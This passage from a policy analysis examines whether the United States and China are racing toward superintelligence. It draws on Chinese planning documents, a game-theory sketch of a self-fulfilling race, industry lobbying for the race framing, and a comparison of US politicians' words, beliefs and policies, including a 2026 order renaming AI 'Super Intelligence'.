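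The Beijing institute shows why the two camps can draw different conclusions from the same facts. The state clearly supports AGI research there, but the institute's director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a true AGI must interact with the physical world. The government could fund his work because it wants AGI someday, without having a plan to get there before America. Johnson and CSET show that the state wants AGI, but not that Chinese leaders expect a decisive strategic advantage or would sacrifice other goals to get one.

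Published plans could also leave out a secret program, as public documents in 1943 left out the Manhattan Project. Such a program would still need chips, electricity and scientists, so evidence about computing power is harder to fake than a policy document. But that evidence is ambiguous, because China's modest spending could reflect a lack of interest or a lack of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, getting more chips could change the labs' strategy even if their goals stayed the same.

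Government priorities can change quickly too. Trivium China noted that AI agents had been popular for only a few months before they appeared in the Five-Year Plan. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Party has long judged AI by what it can do for the Party's goals over the next five years. This explains the emphasis on adoption, but it would also lead Beijing to pursue superintelligence if Chinese leaders came to think it was close and useful. Some people in China have begun discussing superintelligence publicly, according to an October 2025 NBC News report that Rendall and colleagues cite.

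On balance, the public evidence suggests that China is not racing now. It does not support assuming that this will last.

### How belief in a race could create one

A race can start even if neither government wants one. Suppose each thinks the best outcome is that both hold back, and the worst is to hold back while the other races. Using invented numbers, say mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back alone 0. A government that is certain the other will hold back will do the same, because 4 is more than 3. If it thinks the other will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4 − 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3 − *p*. Racing becomes the better choice once *p* is more than one third.

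A speech that raised Beijing's estimate from 20% to 40% would therefore be enough to change its policy. Washington would then see China racing and conclude that it had been right. Each government would end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

The result is worse if leaders believe that the winner gains lasting dominance. Racing alone might then be worth 5, more than mutual restraint. Racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, so reassurance would no longer help. If Chinese leaders were persuaded by American talk of a decisive strategic advantage, that talk could therefore do more damage than talk of a race.

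Ó hÉigeartaigh warns of such a self-fulfilling prophecy. Several US statements could alarm Chinese officials. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opened by saying that the United States was racing for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan was published. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at the conference said that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

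One participant's remark doesn't prove an effect on Chinese policy. China's response so far is clearer in chips. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the 15th Five-Year Plan points out that the plan is the first since America and its partners restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors. A full section of the plan is about technological self-reliance. The restrictions aren't the only cause, because China's ambitions in high technology go back decades. American pressure may have strengthened China's wish for its own chips without persuading it to race for superintelligence, although those chips would make such a race easier to join later.

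### Beijing's answer to the American slowdown debate

In September 2026, as Americans argued over whether to slow AI down, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies slow only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered on September 14 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. The state newspaper Global Times reported his reply in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

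Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan University, told Global Times that the US worried China would catch up if the US slowed down or tightened regulation. He thought this fear was pushing safety aside. He also objected to using AI governance to lock in a technological lead. The industry analyst Ma Jihua added that the US would not constrain China's progress. Global Times writes partly for foreigners and has reason to present America as the aggressor, so these remarks are better evidence of Beijing's public position than of its private beliefs.

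That position does not include slowing down. On the eve of a meeting between Trump and Xi, Rapley wrote in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) that Beijing saw runaway AI as a problem for the Americans, whose systems were closer to improving themselves, and that they were welcome to slow down. He compared the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. China can thus reject the race to superintelligence and still refuse to fall behind in AI.

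China also has its own offer to other countries. In the AI+ document, it promises open technology and help for poorer countries in building up their AI. Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and DigiChina's *Forum* on the event describes it as a chance for Beijing to promote an alternative model of AI development. This bid for influence fits the contest over whose technology the world uses much better than it fits a secret race to superintelligence.

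### How other governments describe AI

British leaders have taken superintelligence seriously without treating it as something to win. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke of the threat of "superintelligent" AI and planned an international summit on safety, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary from the time. He invited China, which signed the summit's declaration on AI risks alongside the United States. His successor, Keir Starmer, put economic growth first. Starmer's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was meant to help Britain produce AI as well as buy it. A month later his government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

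The European Union uses the word "race" more freely. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over, and announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion of investment. She was concerned that Europe would depend on other countries' technology. In May she said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. Her timetable was close to the short one in the race argument, but she did not conclude that Europe had to reach superintelligence first.

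India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit with France and spoke there about access to AI, particularly for poorer countries. For governments without a frontier AI company, the more likely danger is having to depend on a company in another country.

Russian president Vladimir Putin came closest to the American framing when he told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* cites his comment as typical of the growing talk of an arms race. But Putin also said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share what it learned. Russia has not become a leading developer of AI.

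## Who promoted the framing in Washington, and why

The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is thin, so American officials must have got much of that belief from other sources. Some of it came from companies that wanted something from the government. Transformer gives the fullest account of their lobbying, in an article that draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. But companies were not the only source of the idea. Ted Cruz described an AI race with China at his 2016 hearing, before any of the episodes below.

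### Early pitches

After China published its AI plan in July 2017, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic. It compared the moment to the start of the space race and called for a national strategy to keep America's lead. They proposed one in March 2018 in *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States*, by Crumpler, Kinnucan and colleagues. The study warned of "being left behind" and covered research, industry and AI's social effects. It was fairly cautious and recommended developing the technology safely. Booz Allen paid for the study and employed at least three of its authors, according to BigDATAwire's *Call For U.S. Machine Intelligence Plan Stresses Trust* (2018).

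Booz Allen sells AI services to the government and soon won two large orders for them. In July 2018 it announced a five-year, $885 million order for machine learning work on intelligence data (Booz Allen 2018). In May 2020 the federal government's purchasing agency, GSA, announced that it gave the firm another five-year order, worth $800 million, for the Pentagon's Joint AI Center (GSA 2020). Booz Allen was already a large contractor, so it might have won both orders without the article.

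Its chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, later submitted a statement to senators saying that a "perpetual race of techno-competition" required more partnering and co-investment. He was arguing for steady spending and not yet describing the race to superintelligence, because a perpetual race has no finish line.

Some officials with nothing to sell gave similar warnings. Weinbaum was a researcher at the RAND Corporation, and Shanahan was an Air Force general in charge of defense intelligence. In *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age* (2018), they pointed to the billions of dollars that China had pledged for AI and feared that adversaries would steal America's advantage. Generals have budgets to defend, but they don't profit from contracts.

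Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted lighter rules. He testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica misused data on millions of Facebook users. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked what kind of regulation would not help, Zuckerberg said American companies had to be free to innovate in areas like face recognition or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors", according to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*. In the same answer he accepted that companies should get special consent for face recognition. This one remark had no obvious benefit for Facebook, but AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) found that companies and security officials went on to use the same argument against privacy and antitrust rules.

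Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete, according to New Yorker reporting that Transformer recounts. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". There is no sign that OpenAI got the public money, and it eventually raised billions from Microsoft instead.

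### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise lawmakers and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which all sell computing services to the government.

In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

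The commission got part of what it requested. By Transformer's figures, the Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, a large increase but far less than fivefold. The October 2022 export controls went further than the commission had asked, covering advanced chips as well as the equipment. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the controls a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing power behind frontier AI. It also notes that the government added restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

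Schmidt continued this work through the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank he founded after the commission closed. SCSP warns that the world would become "much less free and open" if Chinese firms controlled key digital technologies. This warning is about whose technology the world uses, not about superintelligence.

### Advisers and funders in the Biden years

The idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance came to the White House largely through people worried about AI's dangers. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, the chip controls originated with a few officials who had overlapped at Georgetown's research center CSET and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology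 advisers.

Transformer says that fear of AGI partly drove the controls, but also that key officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT came out almost eight weeks after the controls, so more ordinary worries about Chinese military power probably explain a good part of them.

By the end of Biden's term the concern seems to have dominated. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his top officials came back to China. Amadori and colleagues quote the reporters' summary: "Nothing else matters, they basically said." Because it paraphrases private conversations, it is better evidence of the general mood than of any one official's view.

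Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and focused partly on global catastrophes, funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had also given OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer discloses these ties and its own. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist.

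These funders cared about who was ahead for a different reason than Booz Allen did. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control may want the most careful developers to have a long lead, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei argued. Limiting China's access to chips serves that aim, though it also spreads the belief that there is a race.

In Congress, companies did more to promote the framing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses frequently invoked rivalry between countries. After they linked unrestricted AI development to American values, several senators repeated the link. Witnesses could cite China as a rival that U.S. rules would help, but Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI cited it as an example of what rules look like, warning senators against adopting regulations like China's.

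### Scale AI and the second Trump administration

Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The advertisement read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". A code below the words linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

Wang's company, Scale, supplied data and AI services to the military and got a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. He had made this case before, telling a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States and that whichever country adopted new technology for war-fighting fastest would win.

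Six months after the advertisement, the administration's AI Action Plan called for the government, especially the Pentagon, to buy AI faster. This policy suited Scale, and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director there, was by then one of Trump's main technology officials in the White House. But Trump had other reasons to favor the industry. Transformer notes that Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others had each given $1 million to his inauguration fund.

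The race argument continued under Trump, but it led to a different conclusion about chips. Several of his advisers doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". If AGI is not near, it matters less to deny China chips and more to sell American technology everywhere. Nvidia had argued for such sales and called export controls "misguided".

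By September 2025, speakers at one event were asking for very different things, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, wanted to spread American technology abroad. Cruz wanted to put beating China ahead of regulation. Companies and investors would also use the race argument in advertising against state AI laws and through super PACs.

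### OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan

In its March 2025 comments on the coming Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, by Transformer's count. The Wire China quotes the company as writing that without such policies, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

The premise that America must stay ahead of China does not by itself support any of the requests below. Each request depends on a further claim, and these claims are largely unrelated.

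| OpenAI's request | What else must be true | The July 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Build data centers faster | Computing power limits American progress, and government rules cause the delays | Fast-tracks AI infrastructure |
| Use more AI in government | Government use strengthens the country or speeds up research | Speeds up purchases |
| Override state AI laws | Obeying them costs enough time or money to shrink the lead | Discourages state AI rules |
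| Loosen copyright limits on training data | Companies could not get the data by paying for it | No change among the measures Transformer lists |

The case for data centers is the strongest, since training and running AI takes enormous amounts of computing power. The copyright case is weaker. If the problem is only that licenses are expensive, the government or OpenAI could pay for them. Competition with China doesn't justify making authors bear the cost instead.

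All four changes would help OpenAI even if China had no AI companies. They may still be good policies, but this explains why a company would use an argument that supports all of them. It is unclear how much the comments achieved. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, before OpenAI sent the comments, and he needed little persuading to remove regulations.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) explains the focus on China, rather than on economic growth or medical research, by arguing that rivalry with China is essentially the only effective way to win support from both parties for government resources. Once lawmakers accept something as a threat to national survival, measures that were hard to justify start to look necessary. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

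AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how the requests have also grown, from lighter rules to subsidies, direct investment and export controls.

### What the promoters' gains prove

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called the industry's warnings about China "a really convenient narrative" in AI Now Institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*. She was right that it was convenient, but a company that benefits from warning about China can still be correct.

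When a promoter has an interest in a claim and would make it whether or not it was true, the sensible response is to look for somebody else's evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing. If a company that profits from the claim would make it 90% of the time, true or false, hearing it from that company should neither raise nor lower the estimate. Now suppose that a source with no stake also makes the claim, and would do so 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The estimate should then rise to about 56%, since 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14) is about 0.56.

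That evidence supports only some of the promoters' claims. CNAS, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2019 that Xi and other Chinese leaders considered being at the forefront of AI critical to future military and economic power. Xi had told a study session in October 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. So Booz Allen and Schmidt's commission were right that China wanted to lead. Altman's reported claim is much harder to defend, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI even eight years later. CNAS also found a large gap between American commentary on China's AI efforts and the facts.

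Self-interest also doesn't reliably show what the promoters believed. Werner thinks companies that profit from geopolitical conflict, and their investors, care mainly about money. But she finds that Amodei and Altman expressed a deep conviction in their early writings that AI is winner-take-all. The two motives can coexist. Shortly after publishing Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. He profits if others act on his argument, but he has also invested on the assumption that it is right.

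Some of those who cite the race have accepted rules that cost them money. Su said that AMD's most advanced chips "should be export controlled", although AMD would earn more by selling them. Amodei's call for governments to be able to block dangerous models would apply to Anthropic's own products. His opposition to chip sales is weaker evidence that he is sincere, because blocking those sales holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

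The same test applies to the critics. Transformer depends on a foundation that helped spread the idea of a race to AGI, so self-interest might have led it to leave the foundation out of its article. Its decision to include the foundation is a reason to trust its account of the funding somewhat more, though the article could still be wrong about China.

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The "missile gap" of 1958 to 1961 is probably the best-known American example. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence predicted that it could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and some journalists and Air Force officers warned that the United States was falling dangerously behind. The Air Force used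 the gap to argue for more missiles and bombers. Democrats used it against the Eisenhower administration, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number of operational missiles was apparently about four, and the United States had many times more. The promoters were wrong about the gap, but the Soviet Union was a real rival that was trying to build such missiles, and by the end of the decade it had more than a thousand. A mistaken belief about an AI race could last much longer, because satellites can count launch sites but can't measure how close a laboratory is to superintelligence.

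## What it means for a politician to adopt the framing

Adopting the race-to-superintelligence framing can mean expressing it in public, believing it, or acting on it when they have something to lose by doing so. A politician can do any one of these without the other two. For example, a lobbyist can persuade a politician to repeat an argument without persuading them that it is true, and a politician who thinks it is true may still vote the other way.

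### In word

A politician adopts the framing in words by saying publicly that rival powers are racing to build superintelligence, that the winner will dominate, and that winning must therefore take priority. Mentioning an AI race isn't enough. For example, Roll Call reported that Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the United States was "on the precipice of losing the AI race". His evidence was that China was building coal-fired power plants. Barr was describing a contest over electricity, which a country could lose even if no one ever built superintelligence.

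CIA Director John Ratcliffe, a former Republican congressman, came much closer in December 2026. He called advanced AI systems "digital nuclear weapons" and said that whoever won the technological race would dominate the world, according to Enikos' *CIA* (2026). Enikos is a Greek news site, so his English wording may have differed slightly. Ratcliffe named the rival and what the winner would gain. But someone could compare AI to nuclear weapons because they expect superintelligence, or because today's systems are already good at breaking into computers.

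Politicians also have reasons to use the framing without believing it. It can win votes for a policy they already wanted, and it is easy to repeat.

### In belief

A politician adopts the framing in belief if they think its premises are true. Nobody can observe this directly, but some evidence is better than a speech. A forecast with a date is more informative than a slogan because it can turn out to be wrong, and remarks made in private or after leaving office are more informative than remarks to voters or donors. Preparations may be the best evidence. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would have good reason to protect AI companies' algorithms as carefully as weapons designs, and to plan for the possibility that China developed it first.

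An official could believe all of this and not say so, for fear that talking about lasting dominance might push China into racing, or that they might look foolish for bringing up superintelligence.

A politician can also accept some of the framing's premises and draw the opposite conclusion. Someone who expects superintelligence soon but doubts that anyone could control it has a reason to stop the race. Evidence that a senator takes superintelligence seriously therefore does not show that the senator wants to win a race to it.

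### In policy

A politician adopts the framing in policy when they give up something else they want for the sake of the lead in AI. Many decisions don't test this. If a senator who dislikes regulation votes against AI rules and cites China, the vote fits the framing, but it also fits the senator's opposition to regulation. It would be stronger evidence if the same senator supported strict security rules to keep Chinese spies out of AI companies, or if a Democrat with environmentalist supporters backed faster permits for gas plants that power data centers.

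Trump's immigration policy is one test of whether he put the AI lead above everything else. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of them born abroad. A president with that priority would probably have exempted those researchers from the start. Trump let his officials grant exemptions in the national interest but made none for AI as a field.

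The result of this test doesn't prove what a politician believes. A believer may fail it because they lack authority over the decision, lose the vote, or disagree with other believers about how to win. An official who thinks superintelligence is decades away could pass it by denying China advanced chips to slow its weapons programs, giving up the same export sales as a believer would.

### What studies of political language measure

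Most research on the framing deals with words, since speeches and articles are easy to collect. The earliest studies counted news articles. Among more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019, the number describing AI as a competition grew. But coverage of other AI topics grew faster, so the share of AI articles describing a competition peaked in 2015, two years before China published the national plan that alarmed US policymakers.

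Most of those articles used the language of competition to explain events, while a growing share used it to call for action or to criticize the idea of an arms race. In the United States, the people using it to call for action came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. A count that ignored purpose would have grouped these people with their critics, because an article arguing that there is no AI arms race also contains the words "AI arms race".

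In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach looked for recurring themes rather than counting phrases. She studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people testified for a total of 15 hours. She first classified the witnesses, who came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She then traced how they described AI's past and future, and how they used those descriptions to argue for some kinds of regulation and to present others as infeasible or even anti-American.

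Unlike a count, this method shows how an argument moves from a witness to a senator, but it can't show how many senators believed the argument. Six hearings of one subcommittee also may not be typical of Congress, and two of the six were about journalism and election deepfakes, where superintelligence would rarely come up. Leach regards much of the talk about AGI as hype, so she could mistake a senator who had good reasons to take AGI seriously for one who was repeating an industry story.

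Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard covers all of Congress, but its ratings from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) are poor evidence about the race framing. The ratings combine votes with statements, so they don't separate adoption in word from adoption in policy, and the interesting cases are members whose votes and statements disagree. Averages can also hide a split within a party, since a party with half its members at 1 and half at 5 averages 3, the same as a party whose members all score 3.

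Being an AI booster is different from wanting to win a race. A member who likes AI because it might cure diseases could score 5 in Newsweek's ratings without caring about China. Another who wanted both an American lead and strict safety testing could score low on regulation. Newsweek also misapplied its own ratings after the midterms, describing two of five defeated Republican senators as 60%, apparently because it counted a third who had taken large donations from the AI industry.

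Trump's order renaming AI has made word counts even harder to interpret. A search of new federal documents for "super intelligence" will now find many more uses of the term, even if no official's expectations have changed.

### Officials under Biden and Trump

The senior Biden officials who spoke to Axios reporters before leaving office in January 2025 come closest to believing the framing. They had no election left to win when they described their preoccupation with China, but concern about China need not extend to superintelligence. However, Ben Buchanan, the former White House technology adviser, told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that AGI, a term he disliked, would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency.

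The Biden administration's policies were more mixed. Its chip controls cost American companies sales, as the policy test requires. But Biden also made developers report safety tests of their most powerful models, and in November 2024 he and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. His officials did not subordinate every other AI question to China, though they may have thought about China constantly. These policies could also fit a careful version of the framing, since Aschenbrenner and Amodei both wanted a lead partly so that some of it could be used for safety.

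Trump talks about a race more often than about superintelligence. In November 2025, he said in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The next month, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he linked leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains".

Dominance can mean military supremacy or a large market share, and Trump's orders mostly point to the second. In July 2025 he ordered a national effort to export complete packages of American AI. His stated aim was to have the world adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models", according to George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). His administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, predicted that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem"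 would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. On this view, a country wins by having the most users, whether or not it reaches superintelligence first.

The Genesis Mission is a partial exception. In the order published in the Federal Register, Trump described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A commission advising Congress had recommended a similar-sounding program in 2024 to acquire AGI. But the order directs the government to use the Genesis Mission to train AI models on federal scientific data and to build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Its stated purpose is scientific discovery, which a government could want without expecting AI to surpass people, though believers in the race could reply that automated research is how superintelligence would begin.

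Trump's order of June 2, 2026, on advanced AI is hard to classify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that it treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Officials will measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and developers may give the government access to the most capable ones before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). A president might avoid licensing because it takes time and he is determined to reach superintelligence first, or simply because he prefers light regulation, as Trump generally does.

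His decisions that involved trade-offs are more informative, and they count against his having adopted the framing. He restricted skilled immigration and allowed sales of H200 chips to China. Even if he wanted to make China depend on American technology, selling the chips would be a strange choice for someone who thought computing power would soon decide who ruled the world.

Two of Trump's advisers rejected the framing's premises. David Sacks, then White House AI czar, wrote on X in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves all the others behind, had been wrong. He observed that the leading models had instead ended up with similar abilities. Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a distraction. Both men still wanted America to win, which to Sacks meant a large share of the world market. AI has advanced a great deal since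 they wrote, so either may have changed his mind.

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026). His statement resembles the premise that keeping the lead matters more than other goals, since it ranks losing the race above every other danger from AI. However, he was speaking to the Economic Club of New York, and a Treasury secretary could easily have meant losing markets.

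### Members of Congress

Ted Cruz is the clearest example of why talking about a race is weak evidence that a politician believes in a race to superintelligence. At his 2016 hearing, he warned that losing leadership in AI to China, Russia and others would put the United States at a "technological disadvantage" and could have grave implications for national security. Few politicians expected superintelligence soon at that time, six years before ChatGPT. Cruz has since used the race to argue for lighter regulation, but he favors lighter regulation for many other industries too, so his position on AI rules would probably be the same if China had no AI companies.

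Two Republicans who spoke at a Washington think tank in June 2026 went further in describing what was at stake. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that AI "has the ability to create superpowers". Quaggin reported that Mast compared AI to the spider that gave Spider-Man his abilities, with America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana called the contest "a moral race" as well as an economic and military one, and said that America must not lose it.

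Mast's comparison comes close to describing a decisive strategic advantage, but neither man gave a date for superintelligence or explained how it would produce lasting control. Their policies are better evidence of commitment than Cruz's because both men sponsored bills to limit chip sales to China, opposing a president of their own party. That is a real political sacrifice, but it doesn't show that they would also accept higher electricity bills or more immigration for the sake of the lead.

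Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that Leach studied. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off nearly all AI trade and research cooperation with China. That September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department before release, to be evaluated for dangers including loss of human control. Hawley takes both China and superintelligence seriously but would accept delays at home. He might want a lead over China large enough to allow for those delays, as Aschenbrenner recommends, though he has more often defended his proposals as protection for workers, children and families.

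Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, shares one of the framing's premises but rejects its conclusion. In 2025 he said that well-informed people feared humans might lose control of AI, and in December he called for a national moratorium on new data centers. His main argument was that a few billionaires were pushing the technology on everyone else. A senator who believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to propose a moratorium for the United States alone, because it would slow the country in any race.

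The table classifies each politician by the public evidence. "Unknown" means that their words and decisions fit both belief and disbelief.

| Politician | In word | In belief | In policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Biden officials, January 2025 | China above all else, in private | Probably in part; Buchanan expected AGI soon | Partly: costly chip controls, but also safety reporting and talks with China |
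| Trump | A race for dominance, usually of markets and standards | Little evidence | No: chip sales to China and limits on skilled visas |
| Sacks | A race for market share | No, as of August 2025 | No: favored the technology-stack approach |
| Krishnan | A race that America should win without AGI | No, as of 2025 | No: favored the technology-stack approach |
| Ratcliffe | Close to the full framing | Unknown | Unknown |
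| Cruz | Race talk since 2016 | Unknown | Unclear: his policies match his general views on regulation |
| Mast | Close to the full framing | Unknown | Partly: opposed his own president on chips |
| Banks | A race that America can't afford to lose | Unknown | Partly: opposed his own president on chips |
| Hawley | Rivalry with China, alongside other goals | Takes superintelligence seriously | Partly: would cut off China but also slow releases at home |
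| Sanders | No | Fears loss of control | No: wants to pause data centers |

No one in the table clearly adopts the framing in all three ways. The politicians fall furthest short in the belief column, because most have never said when superintelligence might arrive or why it would bring lasting control. Some may hold such views privately, but the public evidence suggests that many more American leaders believe in a contest with China than in a race to superintelligence.

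### Did Trump's "Super Intelligence" order reveal a belief?

Trump's order of September 29, 2026, at first looks like strong evidence against that conclusion. He titled it "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" and opened by declaring that America "stands at the forefront of a new technological revolution in intelligence", according to the text published by Targeted News Service. Read alone, these lines might suggest that he believed superintelligence had arrived.

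The order's legal effect is much smaller. Agencies are to use the new name in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. Trump ordered the change only to the "maximum extent permitted by law".

Trump's order applies the new name, "Super Intelligence", to everything that federal law already defines as AI, not only to systems that surpass people. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This includes spam filters and software that recommends films.

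The reasons Trump gave were also about the name. A week earlier he had told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The White House added in its fact sheet that the old name implied these tools merely copy human thinking. None of these reasons depends on a forecast about future AI. Trump also probably wouldn't have used an online poll to choose the name if he had thought the technology was the most dangerous in history.

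The order may also have had a political motive. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described it as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Technology executives signed a separate accord with the White House the same day, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But if the aim was to reassure people, the name was an odd choice, because people who fear AI had been using "superintelligence" for what they feared most.

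Trump could still sincerely think that today's AI, which China also has, deserves the name. The race framing requires a different belief, about a future system powerful enough to give its first owner lasting control. Science adviser Michael Kratsios did not describe such a system when he spoke to the UN Security Council six days before the order. According to Wiley, he talked about economic growth, scientific discovery and competitiveness, described American work on model testing and cybersecurity, promoted American technology, and opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

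Federal agencies had used such terms loosely before. In 2024, NASA told FedScoop that the terms AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) in one of its older frameworks "could now be viewed as generative AI", which refers to ordinary systems that produce text or images.

The order is therefore best read as renaming existing technology, but the new name may have practical consequences. Wiley warned that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards. The name could also confuse the debate about dangerous AI, because a law restricting the development of superintelligence would also cover spam filters if Congress used the executive branch's definition.

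The definition of Super Intelligence that Kratsios had to draft for Congress by November 28 is better evidence of what officials believe than the name itself. If he limited the term to systems that outperform human experts, he would be separating it from ordinary AI and accepting that such systems are realistic enough to need a law. If he kept the existing definition, federal law would have two names for the same technology and would still lack a term for the systems that the race is supposed to produce.

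## How foreign-policy priorities become AI decisions

A president whose top priority is to beat China still has to decide which chips Nvidia may sell there. Two ideas from international relations theory, securitization and the two-level game, help explain how leaders turn such a priority into a decision. The two ideas lead to different predictions, and the United States has changed its chip rules often enough since 2022 to test them.

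### Securitization

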